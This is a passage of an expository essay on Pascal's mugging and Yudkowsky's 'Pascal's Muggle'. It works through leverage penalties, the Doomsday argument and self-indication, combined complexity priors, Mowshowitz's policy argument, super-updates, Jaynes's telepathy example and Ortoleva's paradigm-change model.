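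Hanson's argument supports penalizing the position, since it depends on how many people in a given world can occupy a position of great leverage, whatever that world's laws are. Yudkowsky also describes a picture of reality in which the complexity and leverage penalties would both be correct. Every possible universe receives an amount of "realness" that depends on how simple its program is, and that realness is divided equally among the universe's causal elements. In a universe with N elements, each gets 1/N of the total, but the total doesn't shrink as N grows, so physicists can still compare theories by their simplicity and fit to the data. Yudkowsky offers this picture to show that the two penalties are consistent, and admits he is confused about what "realness" could mean.

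So the Muggle can accept the equations as long as she denies C, and she can deny it in three ways. She can say that the vast future will never happen. Her prior doesn't penalize this, because Hanson's count covers only people who exist, and if humanity dies out early, there are no googolplex people for anyone to be responsible for. She can also say that we are not where we seem to be. If one in 10^18 of the googolplex people is a simulated or hallucinating copy of an early human, this option has a weight of 500 × 10^−18, which is still vastly greater than 500/N.

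The Muggle can instead say that the future will happen whatever we do, so nobody here has any leverage. But she is supposed to regard herself as a random draw from everyone who ever exists, and if N people ever exist, her chance of being among the first 10^11 is only 10^11/N, which is hardly better than C.

The first option is therefore far more likely, so she should believe the equations and expect humanity to die out, or at least stay small. A commenter who worked through Yudkowsky's picture found the same tendency on a larger scale. Dividing up each universe's realness favors universes with many habitable planets whose inhabitants almost never spread beyond them, because a civilization that spread would take up realness that would otherwise go to observers like us.

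### Certainty that the future will be small

This is very close to the Doomsday argument, in which we infer from our early position that not many people will come after us. According to *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived it in the early 1980s and John Leslie first put it in print in 1989. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* gives an example in which one hypothesis has a thousand times as many people as the other. If you are a random draw from everyone who ever lives, your place in the order of births is a thousand times more probable on the smaller total, so even odds become 1,000 to 1 in its favor. For a future of a googolplex people, the same step leads to the Muggle's near-certainty that it won't happen. The Doomsday argument counts against any populous future, including one that nobody can influence, while the leverage penalty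 counts only against our being responsible for it. But both rely on the random draw, so it is hard to accept Hanson's reasoning and reject Carter's. When one commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* was bothered by the resemblance, another replied that the Doomsday argument goes wrong only when people ignore the other things they know, such as how fast the population is growing. That knowledge may be enough to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1, but no population data could overcome odds of a googolplex to one.

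Being certain that there will be no vast future is at first a little more acceptable than rejecting the equations, because it doesn't contradict anything we have observed. Nobody has data showing that humanity will last long enough to create a googolplex people. But suppose our descendants abolish war, settle a thousand galaxies and build a dark-energy computer that 10^50 people live in. A Muggle among them would still be certain that something was about to stop them. She could not say what, and ruling out every disaster she could think of would not change her mind.

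Denying C does not protect physics for long either, because penalizing the position gives sensible results about physics only while humanity is in serious danger. The odds on T stayed at 500 to 1 only because humanity had an even chance of failing. Suppose that humanity becomes much safer, say by getting better at avoiding wars, and the chance of failure falls to one in a million. By the formula above, the odds on T become 1,000 × 10^−6, which is 1,000 to 1 against. The Muggle then has to reject T, even though the data on dark energy have not changed.

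*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* argues that before considering our place in the order of births, we should multiply the prior of each hypothesis by the number of people it implies, because we are more likely to exist at all if there are more people. Bostrom calls this the self-indication assumption. The multiplication exactly cancels the Doomsday argument. In the table, it raises the last row from 500/N back to 500, so the Muggle can believe in both the equations and an even chance of a vast future. But it also removes the leverage penalty, which was the only thing keeping enormous numbers from dominating her decisions.

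A further problem arises if some of the googolplex people are deceived about where they are. Even if only one in 10^18 is deceived, these people vastly outnumber the real early humans, and the self-indication assumption counts every one of them in favor of the hypothesis. The Muggle would then be practically certain that the vast future exists and that she is a simulation or a hallucination inside it. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds several arguments for the assumption flawed or inconclusive, and concludes that anyone who wants to reject the Doomsday argument will have to do it some other way.

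The standard objection to the self-indication assumption is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher, who tells physicists not to bother with an experiment because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) argues that the Doomsday argument is presumptuous in the opposite direction, since it also produces extreme certainty about distant places that no one has observed. The paper adds that the Doomsday argument can lead to solipsism when a person applies it to herself. If a small population makes a random draw more likely to pick her, then the best hypothesis is that nobody else exists. The Muggle's reason for expecting a small future is of the same kind.

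*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* supports her less than it might seem to, because its case for extreme confidence starts from the verdict that refusing the Mugger is obviously not irrational. It is not at all obvious that a well-supported theory of dark energy is false, or that humanity is bound to stay small, so there is much less reason to be dogmatic about either claim.

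The Muggle also can't be more certain of her conclusion than of the reasoning behind it. Another commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* argued that an argument may give you almost infinite certainty if its assumptions hold, but you then have to ask whether you are that certain of the assumptions. Suppose she allows a one-in-a-billion chance that she is wrong to treat herself as a random draw from everyone who ever exists. If she is wrong, C has about an even chance, so its overall probability is at least about one in two billion. She can still expect a small future at that probability, but a googolplex divided by two billion has almost a googol digits.

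## Paying the Mugger without believing him

So far the Muggle has treated her disbelief as a reason to keep her money, but a probability far too small to believe in can still justify a payment if the possible benefit is large enough. Yudkowsky realized only shortly before publishing *Pascal's Muggle* that this gives an agent with a leverage penalty a way to react to the hole in the sky.

In the second version of the scene, the Mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars. The agent refuses, citing a prior of about 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and then the sky opens. The agent concedes that no experience could have a likelihood ratio of 3↑↑↑3 to 1, and says the chance that the Mugger is telling the truth is so tiny "that God couldn't find it with an electron microscope". The agent hands over the five dollars anyway. The Mugger congratulates the agent on a feat they will never top, and asks why they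 paid him if they think he is lying.

The answer is a calculation. When the agent woke up that morning, the probability of seeing such a thing was less than one in a billion. If the Mugger is telling the truth, it is not surprising at all, so the likelihood ratio is at least 10^9. That raises the agent's credence from 1/N to about 10^9/N, and

N × 10^9/N = 10^9.

Paying five dollars is therefore worth a billion expected lives, although the agent is practically certain that it will save nobody.

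The same steps work for any likelihood ratio L. A prior of 1/N means odds of 1 to N − 1, which the evidence raises to L to N − 1. The new credence is L/(L + N − 1), and

expected lives = N × L/(L + N − 1).

This can never be greater than L. With L at a billion, the results are:

| Lives promised | Credence after the sky opens | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | about 1,000 |
| 10^9 | 50% | 5 × 10^8 |
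| 10^12 | 0.1% | about 10^9 |
| a googolplex | 10^9 in a googolplex | 10^9 |

When the promise is small, the agent believes the Mugger, and the value of paying is N, the number of lives he names. Once N is much larger than L, the value of paying depends only on the evidence. Offering 3↑↑↑4 lives instead of 3↑↑↑3 would not raise that value, but a more convincing display would.

The display still doesn't help the agent tell an honest Matrix Lord from a lying one. But it makes both more probable, and makes it less probable that the Mugger is just a stranger making up a story. An honest Matrix Lord becomes a billion times more probable than before, though still far less probable than a lying one.

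Yudkowsky thought this agent less stupid than the original Muggle, who does nothing about the sky, but he found the reasoning suspicious and "overly clever". He was nervous about someone handing over money while claiming a probability of 10^9/3↑↑↑3 that it would do any good.

He gave no argument for this unease. Paying for something improbable is not irrational in itself, since people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. The small price also makes the agent look more sensible than it is. At the charity's price of $5,000 per life, a billion expected lives are worth five trillion dollars. An agent that followed its stated reasoning would pay that much, if it had the money, to someone it was certain was lying.

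### One expected life for a penny

A more definite problem arises before the Mugger opens the sky, when there is no evidence and L is 1. The offer is then worth one expected life. Yudkowsky imagines a man who agrees that five dollars is a good price for a life, though reducing the risk of human extinction would do more good for the money. But the man likes to do good on a smaller scale now and then, so he asks whether the Mugger would save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny. The Mugger agrees. The man puts the probability of that at 500/3↑↑↑3, which still comes to one expected life, and pays the penny.

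He has cut the price by a factor of 500 and still expects to save one life, because the leverage penalty shrinks along with the promise. He could keep haggling down to a millionth of a cent.

One reader objected that the whistling man's figure of 1/3↑↑↑3 seems to be his probability after hearing the Mugger's claim, when it ought to be his probability before. The difference would matter if the claim were strong evidence, but anyone can make such a claim, so hearing it changes the probability little. Another reader wondered why, in that case, one shouldn't give the next beggar a penny to save 3↑↑↑3 people. The beggar hasn't offered to save anyone, but a leverage penalty alone gives no reason to think he is much less likely to do it.

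The agent can also consider more than one such hypothesis. It might save 3↑↑↑3 lives with a probability of 1/(3↑↑↑3), or 3↑↑↑3 + 1 lives with a probability of 1/(3↑↑↑3 + 1), and so on for every larger number. Each possibility contributes one expected life, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. The terms no longer grow without bound as they did under the complexity penalty alone, but the agent still can't compare two acts by their expected values.

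The numbers 1/N can't be probabilities if each N is a mutually exclusive hypothesis, because the ones between a googolplex and three googolplexes already add up to about 1.1, and the total can't exceed 1. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* suggested that this might make a leverage penalty unnecessary. The probabilities of there being exactly N people have to sum to 1, so they can't stay above 1/N for all large N, and perhaps an ordinary prior is already strict enough.

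The reply was that the complexity prior makes 3↑↑↑3 far more probable than most numbers of about the same size, because almost all of those take an enormous program to write down, while 3↑↑↑3 takes a very short one. The probabilities must sum to 1, which limits large numbers as a group. A few simple numbers N can still have probabilities far above 1/N, and the Mugger will always name one of them.

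### Why the combined sum converges

Yudkowsky therefore multiplies the two penalties. If the full description of a hypothesis takes K bits, and the hypothesis puts the agent in a position to save N people, its prior is

2^−K × 1/N.

A reader noticed that the leverage penalty resembles the complexity penalty. It takes log₂ N bits to point to one person out of N, and the complexity penalty for that many bits is a factor of 1/N. On this reading, the complexity penalty applies to the bits that describe the universe, and the leverage penalty applies to the bits that specify which of its inhabitants you are.

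Each hypothesis contributes its prior times its N to the expected number of lives saved. The N cancels, leaving 2^−K. These terms add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another, which is the usual convention. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on contribute 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., which never exceeds 1. Before seeing any evidence, then, the agent expects to save at most one life from all the hypotheses combined, including those for every number a Mugger could name.

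Suppose the agent now sees some evidence E. By Bayes's rule, each hypothesis H has its prior multiplied by P(E given H)/P(E), where P(E) is the probability the agent gave to E beforehand. P(E given H) is at most 1, so no hypothesis grows by more than a factor of 1/P(E). The whole sum grows by no more than that either:

expected lives after E ≤ 1/P(E).

With Hanson's looser penalty of 100/N, the limit is 100/P(E), which does not depend on N. If the agent had given the sky opening a probability of one in a billion, the expected number of lives saved, summed over all its hypotheses, is now at most a billion under the stricter penalty and a hundred billion under Hanson's.

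It is only an upper limit, and often a very loose one. Someone who flips a coin 332 times sees a sequence that had a probability of about 10^−100, so the limit rises to a googol lives. But the sequence was just as improbable under every hypothesis about the future of humanity, so the actual expected value doesn't change. It grows only when E is more probable under the hypotheses with many lives at stake than it is overall.

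The proof requires both penalties to apply to every hypothesis, and one commenter described a case where it isn't clear that they do. In this case, the inhabitants of a world can build hypercomputers, machines with no limit on how much they can compute, and use them to run any number of happy lives. Everyone inside the machines sees a floating tag that shows where they are. You see no tag, so if this is your world, you must be one of the people outside who could build the machines. The commenter argued that the laws of such a world might take fairly few bits to describe, so its probability should be small but not astronomically small. Nearly any act of yours would then have an enormous expected value.

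The limit holds only if the missing tag also counts against the world itself, because nearly everyone in that world has a tag. A commenter in the thread suggested this, but noted that it seemed to bring back the Doomsday argument's reasoning, and conceded that the case was a problem. So the convergence depends on the random draw as much as the leverage penalty does.

### The forty-bit limit

Yudkowsky introduced the combined prior to stop the man with the penny and to make the sum converge. His post does not work out how it affects the agent who pays the Mugger after the sky opens. That calculation follows, and it needs only his prior and the price of $5,000 per life.

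Take N to be far larger than the likelihood ratio L. The agent's credence in the Mugger's offer is then about L × 2^−K/N, and multiplying by N gives

expected lives = L × 2^−K.

As before, the value of paying is proportional to the evidence and independent of N, but the complexity penalty has shrunk it. Five dollars given to the charity would save a thousandth of a life, so the agent should pay only if

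L × 2^−K > 1/1000, or 2^K < 1000 × L.

With a likelihood ratio of a billion, 2^K has to be below 10^12, which means that K has to be below about 40 bits. That is the length of five characters of ordinary computer text. It is hard to believe that so few bits could specify the laws of a higher universe and the mind of someone in it who sells lives for five dollars. (Strictly, K should count only what the Mugger's story needs beyond the ordinary account of the world, because our own physics appears in both. This helps him very little, since most of his story isn't about our physics.)

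If the Mugger's story takes 332 bits, the number Yudkowsky used to cancel a googol lives, then even after the sky opens, with a likelihood ratio of 10^9, the offer is worth only 10^9 × 10^−100, or 10^−91, of a life. The agent should keep the money. To justify paying five dollars, the likelihood ratio would have to reach about 10^97, or about 10^298 if the story takes a thousand bits.

So the complexity penalty also removes the behavior that made Yudkowsky's first response attractive. The billion expected lives came from a prior that penalized only leverage, and that prior would also make the agent pay strangers a penny for nothing. With the combined prior, an agent can watch the sky open and still refuse to pay, much as the original Muggle did.

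The refusal is easier to overcome than the Muggle's, because 10^97 is far smaller than a googolplex. A factor of 10^97 corresponds to about 322 bits of evidence. Seventeen tests, each with a likelihood ratio of a million, would provide more than that if they were truly independent, so the agent could in principle gather enough evidence.

The threshold also has a simpler meaning. Suppose that an honest Matrix Lord and a lying one take equally many bits to describe. The liar affects nobody, so only the honest one incurs the leverage penalty, which makes him N times less probable. If q is the agent's credence that the man in the alley is a Matrix Lord of either kind, its credence that he will save N people is about q/N. Then

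expected lives = N × q/N = q.

The agent should hand over five dollars once it thinks the probability q that the Mugger is a Matrix Lord is more than one in a thousand. This rule is much more natural than letting a billion-to-one display multiply the offer's value in lives by a billion, and an agent that follows it at least begins to take the hole in the sky seriously. But q can't exceed 1 however good the display is, so the offer is never worth more than about one expected life, or $5,000. If an honest Matrix Lord's mind were ten bits simpler to describe than a liar's, the limit would be 1,024 lives.

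Small differences in K matter a great deal here, and K depends on the language used to write the programs. In the comments, someone asked why a number like 12,345,346,437,682,315,436 couldn't be one of the basic symbols, which would make it extremely simple. Others replied that the complexities that any two languages assign never differ by more than a constant, roughly the length of a description of one language in the other. Mathematicians can usually ignore this constant, but one of 50 bits would change the evidence the Mugger needs by a factor of about 10^15.

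Oddly, the combined prior can also make a larger promise worth less. One commenter noted that the agent would probably pay more to save 10^(10^100) people than 10^(10^101), because the leverage penalty alone makes the two offers equal and the second number is a little more complex. Another commenter thought this quite normal. If a stranger wants to borrow ten dollars and promises to repay you tomorrow, you may believe him. If he promises to repay a million, or all the money in the world, the offer gets worse, because the probability that he will repay falls faster than the repayment rises.

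### Paying for a smaller good

The agent is uneasy because it has to justify the payment by an outcome it is sure won't happen, but there may be better reasons to pay. One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* agreed that even after the sky opens, the Mugger is extremely unlikely to be able to save 3↑↑↑3 people. But the five dollars could still be well spent even if the Mugger's claim is false, because someone who can open the sky might save a billion people. The reader added that this argument also assumes that people who can't do what they promised are likely to do some weaker version of it.

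The leverage penalty also applies to saving a billion lives, but evidence can overcome a billionfold penalty. For a single life there is practically no penalty. Suppose that after a long enough display the agent is 90% sure that the man is a Matrix Lord, and gives a 1% chance that a Matrix Lord who gets his five dollars will save somebody he would otherwise have let die. Paying is then worth 0.009 of a life, nine times as much as giving to the charity. Both probabilities are far larger than one in a googolplex, so the agent can mean what it says.

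This explains fairly well why most people would pay the Mugger when the sky opened. It doesn't show that the offer as stated is worth taking, and it gives the agent no reason to care which number the Mugger named.

The assumption about weaker versions of the promise is also open to question. Another commenter, writing in character as a Matrix Lord, apologized for his friend's behavior and explained why no deal was possible. A promise is worth something if a trusted third party holds the money and the green button, if someone more powerful will punish a breach, or if the two sides expect to trade again. None of these applies in the alley. The friend will press the button or not as he pleases, whether or not he is paid. This is a good reason to doubt that payment makes much difference, but it can't settle the matter for an agent that adds up expected lives, because even the slightest chance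 that the money has some influence is enough for that agent.

### Paying as a policy

Zvi Mowshowitz also refuses at first and pays afterwards, but without using a leverage penalty. His *Pascal's Muggle Pays* (2017) begins with an apparent contradiction. He wouldn't pay the man who has only told a story, although he thinks the probability that the man is a Matrix Lord is much higher than five in a googolplex. Once the sky opens, he pays and is confident that his readers would too, even though he still thinks he is probably dreaming, hypnotized or insane.

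For Mowshowitz, the display matters because it changes who could profit from a lie. Before it, the Mugger, or anyone else who learns that the agent pays for such stories, can make five dollars by inventing a number. Afterwards, this kind of fraud makes no sense, because tearing open the sky cost the man more than five dollars and someone with his abilities has easier ways to get cash. He might still be lying to collect data for his decision theory conference or to win a bet with another Matrix Lord, but Mowshowitz thinks it would be "nuts" to be 99.999999999% sure that the offer isn't real. Mowshowitz adds that the man could have asked for much more, and that the entertainment and the story were worth five dollars anyway.

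The argument relies on a view about what an agent is choosing. In causal decision theory, the agent considers what this particular payment will cause. In logical or functional decision theory, it chooses the output of its decision procedure and considers everything that depends on that output, including how other people behave because they can predict it. Muggers carry guns because people hand over their wallets at gunpoint. If people paid muggers who pointed bananas at them, muggers would carry bananas. Similarly, an agent that pays for unsupported stories is in effect choosing that people will tell more of them.

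Suppose that paying everyone who claims to be a Matrix Lord attracts one liar a week. That would cost $260 a year, enough to save about a twentieth of a life elsewhere. Paying only people who open the sky would avoid that cost, because no liar can do that, and would keep nearly all the benefit of dealing with real Matrix Lords.

Mowshowitz calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack". He thinks its supporters took the agent's values as fixed, so they had to lower the probabilities to stop the multiplication from producing crazy results. He would split the penalty into two parts, the first of which is a rule against rewarding people for saying larger numbers. If the only reason to believe in 3↑↑↑3 lives is that someone said so, the agent should treat the claim the same as one about 3↑↑↑↑3. But if the number comes from a calculation the agent can check, it should care much more about a chance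 to save 20,000 birds than a chance to save 2,000. He also applies the rule to the agent's own estimates, since people tend to find large exponents when they benefit from them.

The second part is to use Bayes's rule properly and to remember that apparent leverage is often an illusion. Mowshowitz doesn't say how large this discount should be, but he does limit it. He says you are doing it wrong if calculating a bigger impact doesn't make you more excited about an opportunity. This conflicts directly with paying in proportion to the evidence, where the size of the number stops mattering once it is large, whether it came from a stranger or a proof.

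A commenter objected, seemingly decisively, that Mowshowitz describes only real-world losses, such as money lost to liars. Without a leverage penalty, even a minute probability of saving a googolplex people vastly outweighs any of these losses. The $260 a year is negligible next to a googolplex multiplied by 10^−301. An agent that valued lives this way would pay every liar in the city, and another commenter thought it would keep trying to find money for them as desperately as an addict.

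One of Mowshowitz's replies is that his choice is also the choice of everyone who reasons as he does, including the people inside the other simulations and the ancestors of the Matrix Lords. If those ancestors had spent their industrial age swindling one another with stories about Matrix Lords, they might never have built the simulations. The policy therefore affects the same enormous worlds as the Mugger's promise. He also points out that the people in those worlds can't all get the chance to save everyone else.

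That last point is Hanson's counting argument. Mowshowitz admits that he is repeatedly tempted to say there is an obvious leverage penalty here, and that applying Bayes's rule properly often has much the same effect as one. His other main reply is that he chose a decision procedure before the Mugger spoke, when he expected almost nothing from genuine Matrix Lords, and that an agent with limited computing power may keep to its procedure even when its later probabilities don't support it. This reply depends on whether an agent may give up an infinitesimal prior after a shock, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's second response.

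His account of incentives convincingly explains why people ignore the man in the alley and pay the one under the burning sky. It applies much less to the physicist and her dark energy, since nobody gains by deceiving her and she can check the number. It also doesn't make the agent's sum of expected lives converge unless the counting argument is restored.

### A multiverse to fit the prior

Yudkowsky's combined prior needs a different kind of defense because it assigns probabilities, which are supposed to estimate how things are. If its only merit is that it stops an agent from giving money to strangers, it shouldn't affect what the agent believes. One commenter called the proposal an intelligent kludge that patches together two theories when at least one of them must be wrong. Another said that for any two theories, some correction factor will make them compatible, so everything depends on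 whether this one is justified.

Yudkowsky answers this kind of worry by picturing universes that divide their realness among their causal elements. He starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV" multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists physically. Each element's share of realness is 2^−K/N, so an agent that doesn't know which element it is should have exactly the combined prior. The shares also add up to a finite total, which would explain why the agent's expected values converge.

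Yudkowsky takes this reasoning from mathematical logic, where two sets of axioms can't contradict each other if there is a structure in which both are true. The multiverse is such a structure for the two penalties, and it doesn't have to be real to show that they are consistent. This is a modest conclusion, but it answers the objection that the penalties can't work together. He called the realness "magical reality fluid" so that nobody, including himself, would mistake the phrase for an explanation.

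He saw one hint that nature might work this way. In quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probability of each measurement outcome, and on the many-worlds interpretation those probabilities look like a fixed quantity divided among the branches. But he also had to assume that only programs with a finite number of elements exist, or that a finite amount of realness can somehow be divided among infinitely many.

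A commenter made the picture more concrete by imagining one enormous computer that runs every possible program, switching between them. A program K bits long gets a fraction 2^−K of the computer's time and restarts whenever it finishes. If a run takes t steps, each step gets 2^−K/t of the total time. For example, each step of a 10-bit program that runs for a thousand steps gets a little less than a millionth. The steps correspond to Yudkowsky's causal elements.

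The same commenter then found several odd consequences. An observer counts for more if its mind takes more steps to compute. Because the prior depends on the proportion of steps that belong to observers like us, it favors worlds packed with simulations of such observers over a universe like ours, which is mostly empty space. It also favors histories in which civilization keeps falling back to the Stone Age, so that people at our stage appear again and again. But it does not generally favor big universes, so it avoids the error of the presumptuous philosopher.

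Some readers thought none of this could bear on a practical question, because nobody can test whether the multiverse exists. Others suggested treating the shares as part of the agent's preferences. On that view, all the universes exist and the agent divides a limited amount of concern among them, so the Mugger's 3↑↑↑3 people can't receive more than the total. This gives up the idea that the leverage penalty describes anything about the world, but it no longer requires an unexplained fluid.

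Yudkowsky had a practical reason to want an answer. Anyone who designs a self-improving AI that maximizes expected value will have to give it a prior, and with the wrong one its expected values might never converge. He proposed giving the AI the combined prior and some ability to reconsider its assumptions after a sufficiently shocking observation. He described this as his best current idea for making expected values converge over "explosively large possible worlds", but warned that the proposal was recent and "weak even by my standards", and that someone might find flaws in it within an hour of his posting it.

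He first called the matter a "semi-open" problem in Friendly AI, his term for building an AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. A commenter objected that even if the proposal was correct, nobody had a strong enough argument for it to justify building it into a machine, and that some researchers found the preference-based approach at least as plausible. He replied "You're right. Edited" and changed the wording to "wide-open".

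## Revising the prior after shocking evidence

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky also describes how he thinks he would really react, because he disliked the idea of handing over five dollars while claiming to be certain it would do no good. He would refuse to pay at first, and accept that refusing commits him to a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3 that the Mugger is telling the truth. After the sky opens, he would hand over the five dollars, ask if another twenty would buy him some further requests, and promise to listen very carefully if the Mugger wants to explain why 1/3↑↑↑3 was the wrong number.

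The line alludes to Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which a boy who trusts science sees a teacher turn into a cat and realizes he must rethink physics.

Yudkowsky calls this reaction a super-update. It differs from conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule that the new credence in a hypothesis equals the old credence conditional on the evidence. Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a prior of one in a quadrillion and then sees evidence that favors it by a billion to one. If the agent conditionalizes, it ends up at one in a million, still practically sure that the hypothesis is false. If it makes a super-update, it decides that its prior was a mistake and works out what the prior should have been. It may then believe the Mugger, which an agent that only pays in proportion to the evidence never does.

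### Why fallibility alone is not enough

Before the sky opens, the Mugger asks whether someone with an error-prone brain could make 3↑↑↑3 statements of any kind and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky admits that he could not, which seems to imply that the probability he gives the Mugger's claim is too low, and that he should raise it and pay.

He still refuses, because the same argument would apply to every other claim, and his probabilities would then add up to more than 1. Suppose an agent allowed for its own fallibility by giving every claim a probability of at least one in a billion. It could do this for at most a billion mutually exclusive claims, but a pack of cards has far more possible orders than that. The agent must give nearly all of those orders a probability far lower than its general reliability would suggest.

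So something has to single out a claim before the agent worries that it was overconfident in rejecting it. The Mugger's assertion can't be enough, since he can assert as many things as he likes. Yudkowsky holds that strong evidence singles a claim out, and he insists that the agent must actually receive this evidence, not just imagine it.

### Finding out what one's beliefs imply

Yudkowsky's first defense of the super-update is that an agent with limited computing power can't see everything that follows from its beliefs. He imagines someone who accepts a set of mathematical axioms and has to give a probability to a theorem X. X follows from the axioms, but the person can't tell and says 50%. Then someone shows them a lemma Y, which clearly seems to follow from the axioms and to imply X. They now give "X and Y" a probability of 90%, and X alone at least 91%.

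For example, let X be the claim that 2^67 − 1 is not a prime number. Few people could tell whether X is true just by looking at it. Let Y be the claim that 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2^67 − 1. Anyone can check Y by hand, and X follows immediately from Y.

The person went from 50% for X to 90% for "X and Y" because they learned more about what their axioms imply. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, which is to think two things together more probable than one of them alone, but the 50% came before they learned this. An agent with unlimited computing power would have been certain of X from the start, so it would have had nothing to revise.

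An agent's prior for the Mugger's story is also the result of a rough calculation. Nobody has written out the Mugger's universe as a program and counted the bits, and the leverage penalty rests on an argument about random draws that might be wrong. An agent that assigns the story a probability of one in 3↑↑↑3 is guessing what its principles imply, and it may have guessed badly.

This shows that revising a prior can be reasonable, but the analogy with the lemma is imperfect. The lemma shows the person why X is true. The hole in the sky is a good reason to recheck the prior, but it doesn't reveal a mistake in Hanson's counting argument or in the estimate of the story's complexity, and it doesn't show what the right prior is. Yudkowsky seems to recognize this, since he asks for an explanation after seeing the sky.

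### What a good prior should almost never meet

Yudkowsky's other defense is about calibration, the match between an agent's probabilities and how often it turns out to be right. He says that if an agent gives a probability of 10^−100 to something distinctive enough to write down in advance, it should not then see evidence favoring it by 10^10 to 1. If it does, it should ask whether the prior was too low and whether the evidence is weaker than it looks, rather than just update to 10^−90, because an agent with well-calibrated priors would not meet such a case until it was "ten billion days old".

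The ten billion comes from a bound on misleading evidence. Since no probability exceeds 1, a false hypothesis produces evidence of L to 1 in its favor with a probability of at most 1/L. An agent that tests one false hypothesis a day should therefore expect to wait about 10^10 days, or 27 million years, to be misled this badly.

The condition about writing the claim down in advance matters because improbable things happen all the time. Xu's listener had nothing wrong with their prior, since hearing the name was enough to overcome it. Yudkowsky is worried about a claim that the agent singled out beforehand, where the evidence is very strong but not nearly strong enough to overcome the prior.

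Suppose you write down a guess at a hundred random digits, and a friend reads out the digits one at a time. The first ten match your guess. Your prior for matching all hundred was 10^−100, and the ten matches are evidence of 10^10 to 1, so conditionalization puts you at 10^−90. But almost anyone would expect the eleventh digit to match too, because they would suspect a trick.

A rough calculation shows why it is often sensible to suspect the prior. Suppose that when an agent assigns a hypothesis a probability of 10^−100, there is a one in a million chance that it has made a mistake and should have said one in a thousand. The chance that it has made this mistake and the hypothesis is true is then 10^−6 × 10^−3 = 10^−9. If the hypothesis is false, the chance of seeing evidence that favors it by 10^10 to 1 is at most 10^−10. So if true hypotheses reliably produce such evidence, an agent that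 sees it should now favor the hypothesis by at least ten to one.

But an agent that had made this allowance beforehand would have assigned a probability of about 10^−9, not 10^−100, and would have had to pay the Mugger before the sky opened. The Mugger exploits this by asking Yudkowsky to infer his present credence from how he imagines he would react.

### Reviving neglected hypotheses

The example of the friend with the hundred digits can be explained without changing any prior. If you gave a one-in-a-million chance to a trick that would make your whole guess correct, then after the first ten digits match, the trick is 10,000 times more probable than luck. Your real prior for matching all hundred digits was about 10^−6, and you said 10^−100 only because you left the trick out of the calculation.

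The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave an account of this kind in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). He discusses a telepathy experiment in which a Mrs. Stewart guessed 37,100 times which of five kinds of card someone was looking at. She was right 9,410 times, compared with the roughly 7,420 expected by luck. The probability of getting exactly that score by luck is about 10^−139, which looks like enough evidence to overcome any reasonable prior against telepathy.

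Jaynes was not persuaded. The data rule out luck, but they also raise the probability of hypotheses that nobody had listed, such as cheating or errors in the records. Suppose telepathy starts at 10^−20 and cheating at 10^−4, and both make the score equally probable. Cheating is then 10^16 times as probable as telepathy both before and after the experiment. Another million guesses of the same kind would not change that ratio, but better controls against cheating would.

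The same reasoning applies in the alley. With some made-up numbers for the agent's first look at the sky, and a thousand-bit complexity penalty for Matrix Lords, it goes like this:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the experience | Prior × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary man, and the agent's senses are working | almost 1 | 10^−100 | 10^−100 |
| The agent is dreaming, drugged or the victim of a trick | 10^−6 | 10^−3 | 10^−9 |
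| A Matrix Lord who is lying | 10^−301 | 1 | 10^−301 |
| A Matrix Lord who will save N people | 10^−301/N | 1 | 10^−301/N |

The agent should conclude that it is dreaming, drugged or the victim of a trick. It never doubted its senses much before, but conditionalizing on the new evidence is enough to make that explanation more probable than all the others combined.

A super-update changes the prior column itself. The agent decides that the 10^−301/N in the bottom row should never have been there. On Jaynes's account, the agent should next find out whether it has a fever and whether anyone in the street filmed the sky. After a super-update, it should instead recheck the argument for the leverage penalty. Yudkowsky wants it to do both, since he says to question the evidence as well as the prior.

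In practice it can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. Someone who had never thought of cheating gave it no probability, so adding it to the list of hypotheses afterwards isn't strictly conditionalization. But Jaynes's cases mostly favor mundane explanations, so they give the agent little reason to believe the Mugger, and the justification for believing him has to come from the super-update alone.

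### A model of changing one's prior

Economists have a formal model that behaves much like a super-update. Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes an agent that follows Bayes's rule for ordinary news and reconsiders its prior after news it had thought very improbable. An earlier version, Ortoleva (2010), gives the example of an investor whose economic model made a financial crisis look almost impossible. When the crisis comes, she may decide that her model was wrong and choose another. Ortoleva's model is about economic behavior, so it is only an analogue for Pascal's mugging.

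The agent has several possible priors in mind, each with a weight for how plausible it seems, and a threshold. At first it uses only the prior with the largest weight. When it learns that some event E has happened, it checks how probable that prior made E. If the answer is above the threshold, it conditionalizes as usual. Otherwise, it calculates

weight of the prior × probability that the prior gave to E

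for every prior on its list. It switches to the one with the highest score, and conditionalizes that prior on E.

Suppose the threshold is 10^−9. Prior A has a weight of nearly 1 and gave the opening of the sky a probability of 10^−12. Prior B has a weight of only 10^−6, but gave it 10^−3. Since 10^−12 is below the threshold, the agent has to compare them:

A: 1 × 10^−12 = 10^−12

B: 10^−6 × 10^−3 = 10^−9

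B scores a thousand times higher, so the agent switches to B. If B's weight had been 10^−10, its score would have been 10^−13, and the agent would have reconsidered its prior and kept it.

A standard Bayesian would average the two priors by weight and get nearly the same answer after the event, giving B odds of 1,000 to 1. The more important difference is in how the two agents behave beforehand. Suppose A gives the Mugger's claim a probability of 1/N, while B gives a 1% chance that someone who opens the sky is telling the truth. The Bayesian's average includes B, so its probability for the claim is already at least 10^−6 × 10^−3 × 10^−2, or 10^−11. For a large enough N, it has to pay the Mugger at once. Ortoleva's agent ignores B until A fails, so it behaves as Yudkowsky wanted, refusing to pay on the story alone and taking the Mugger seriously only after the sky opens.

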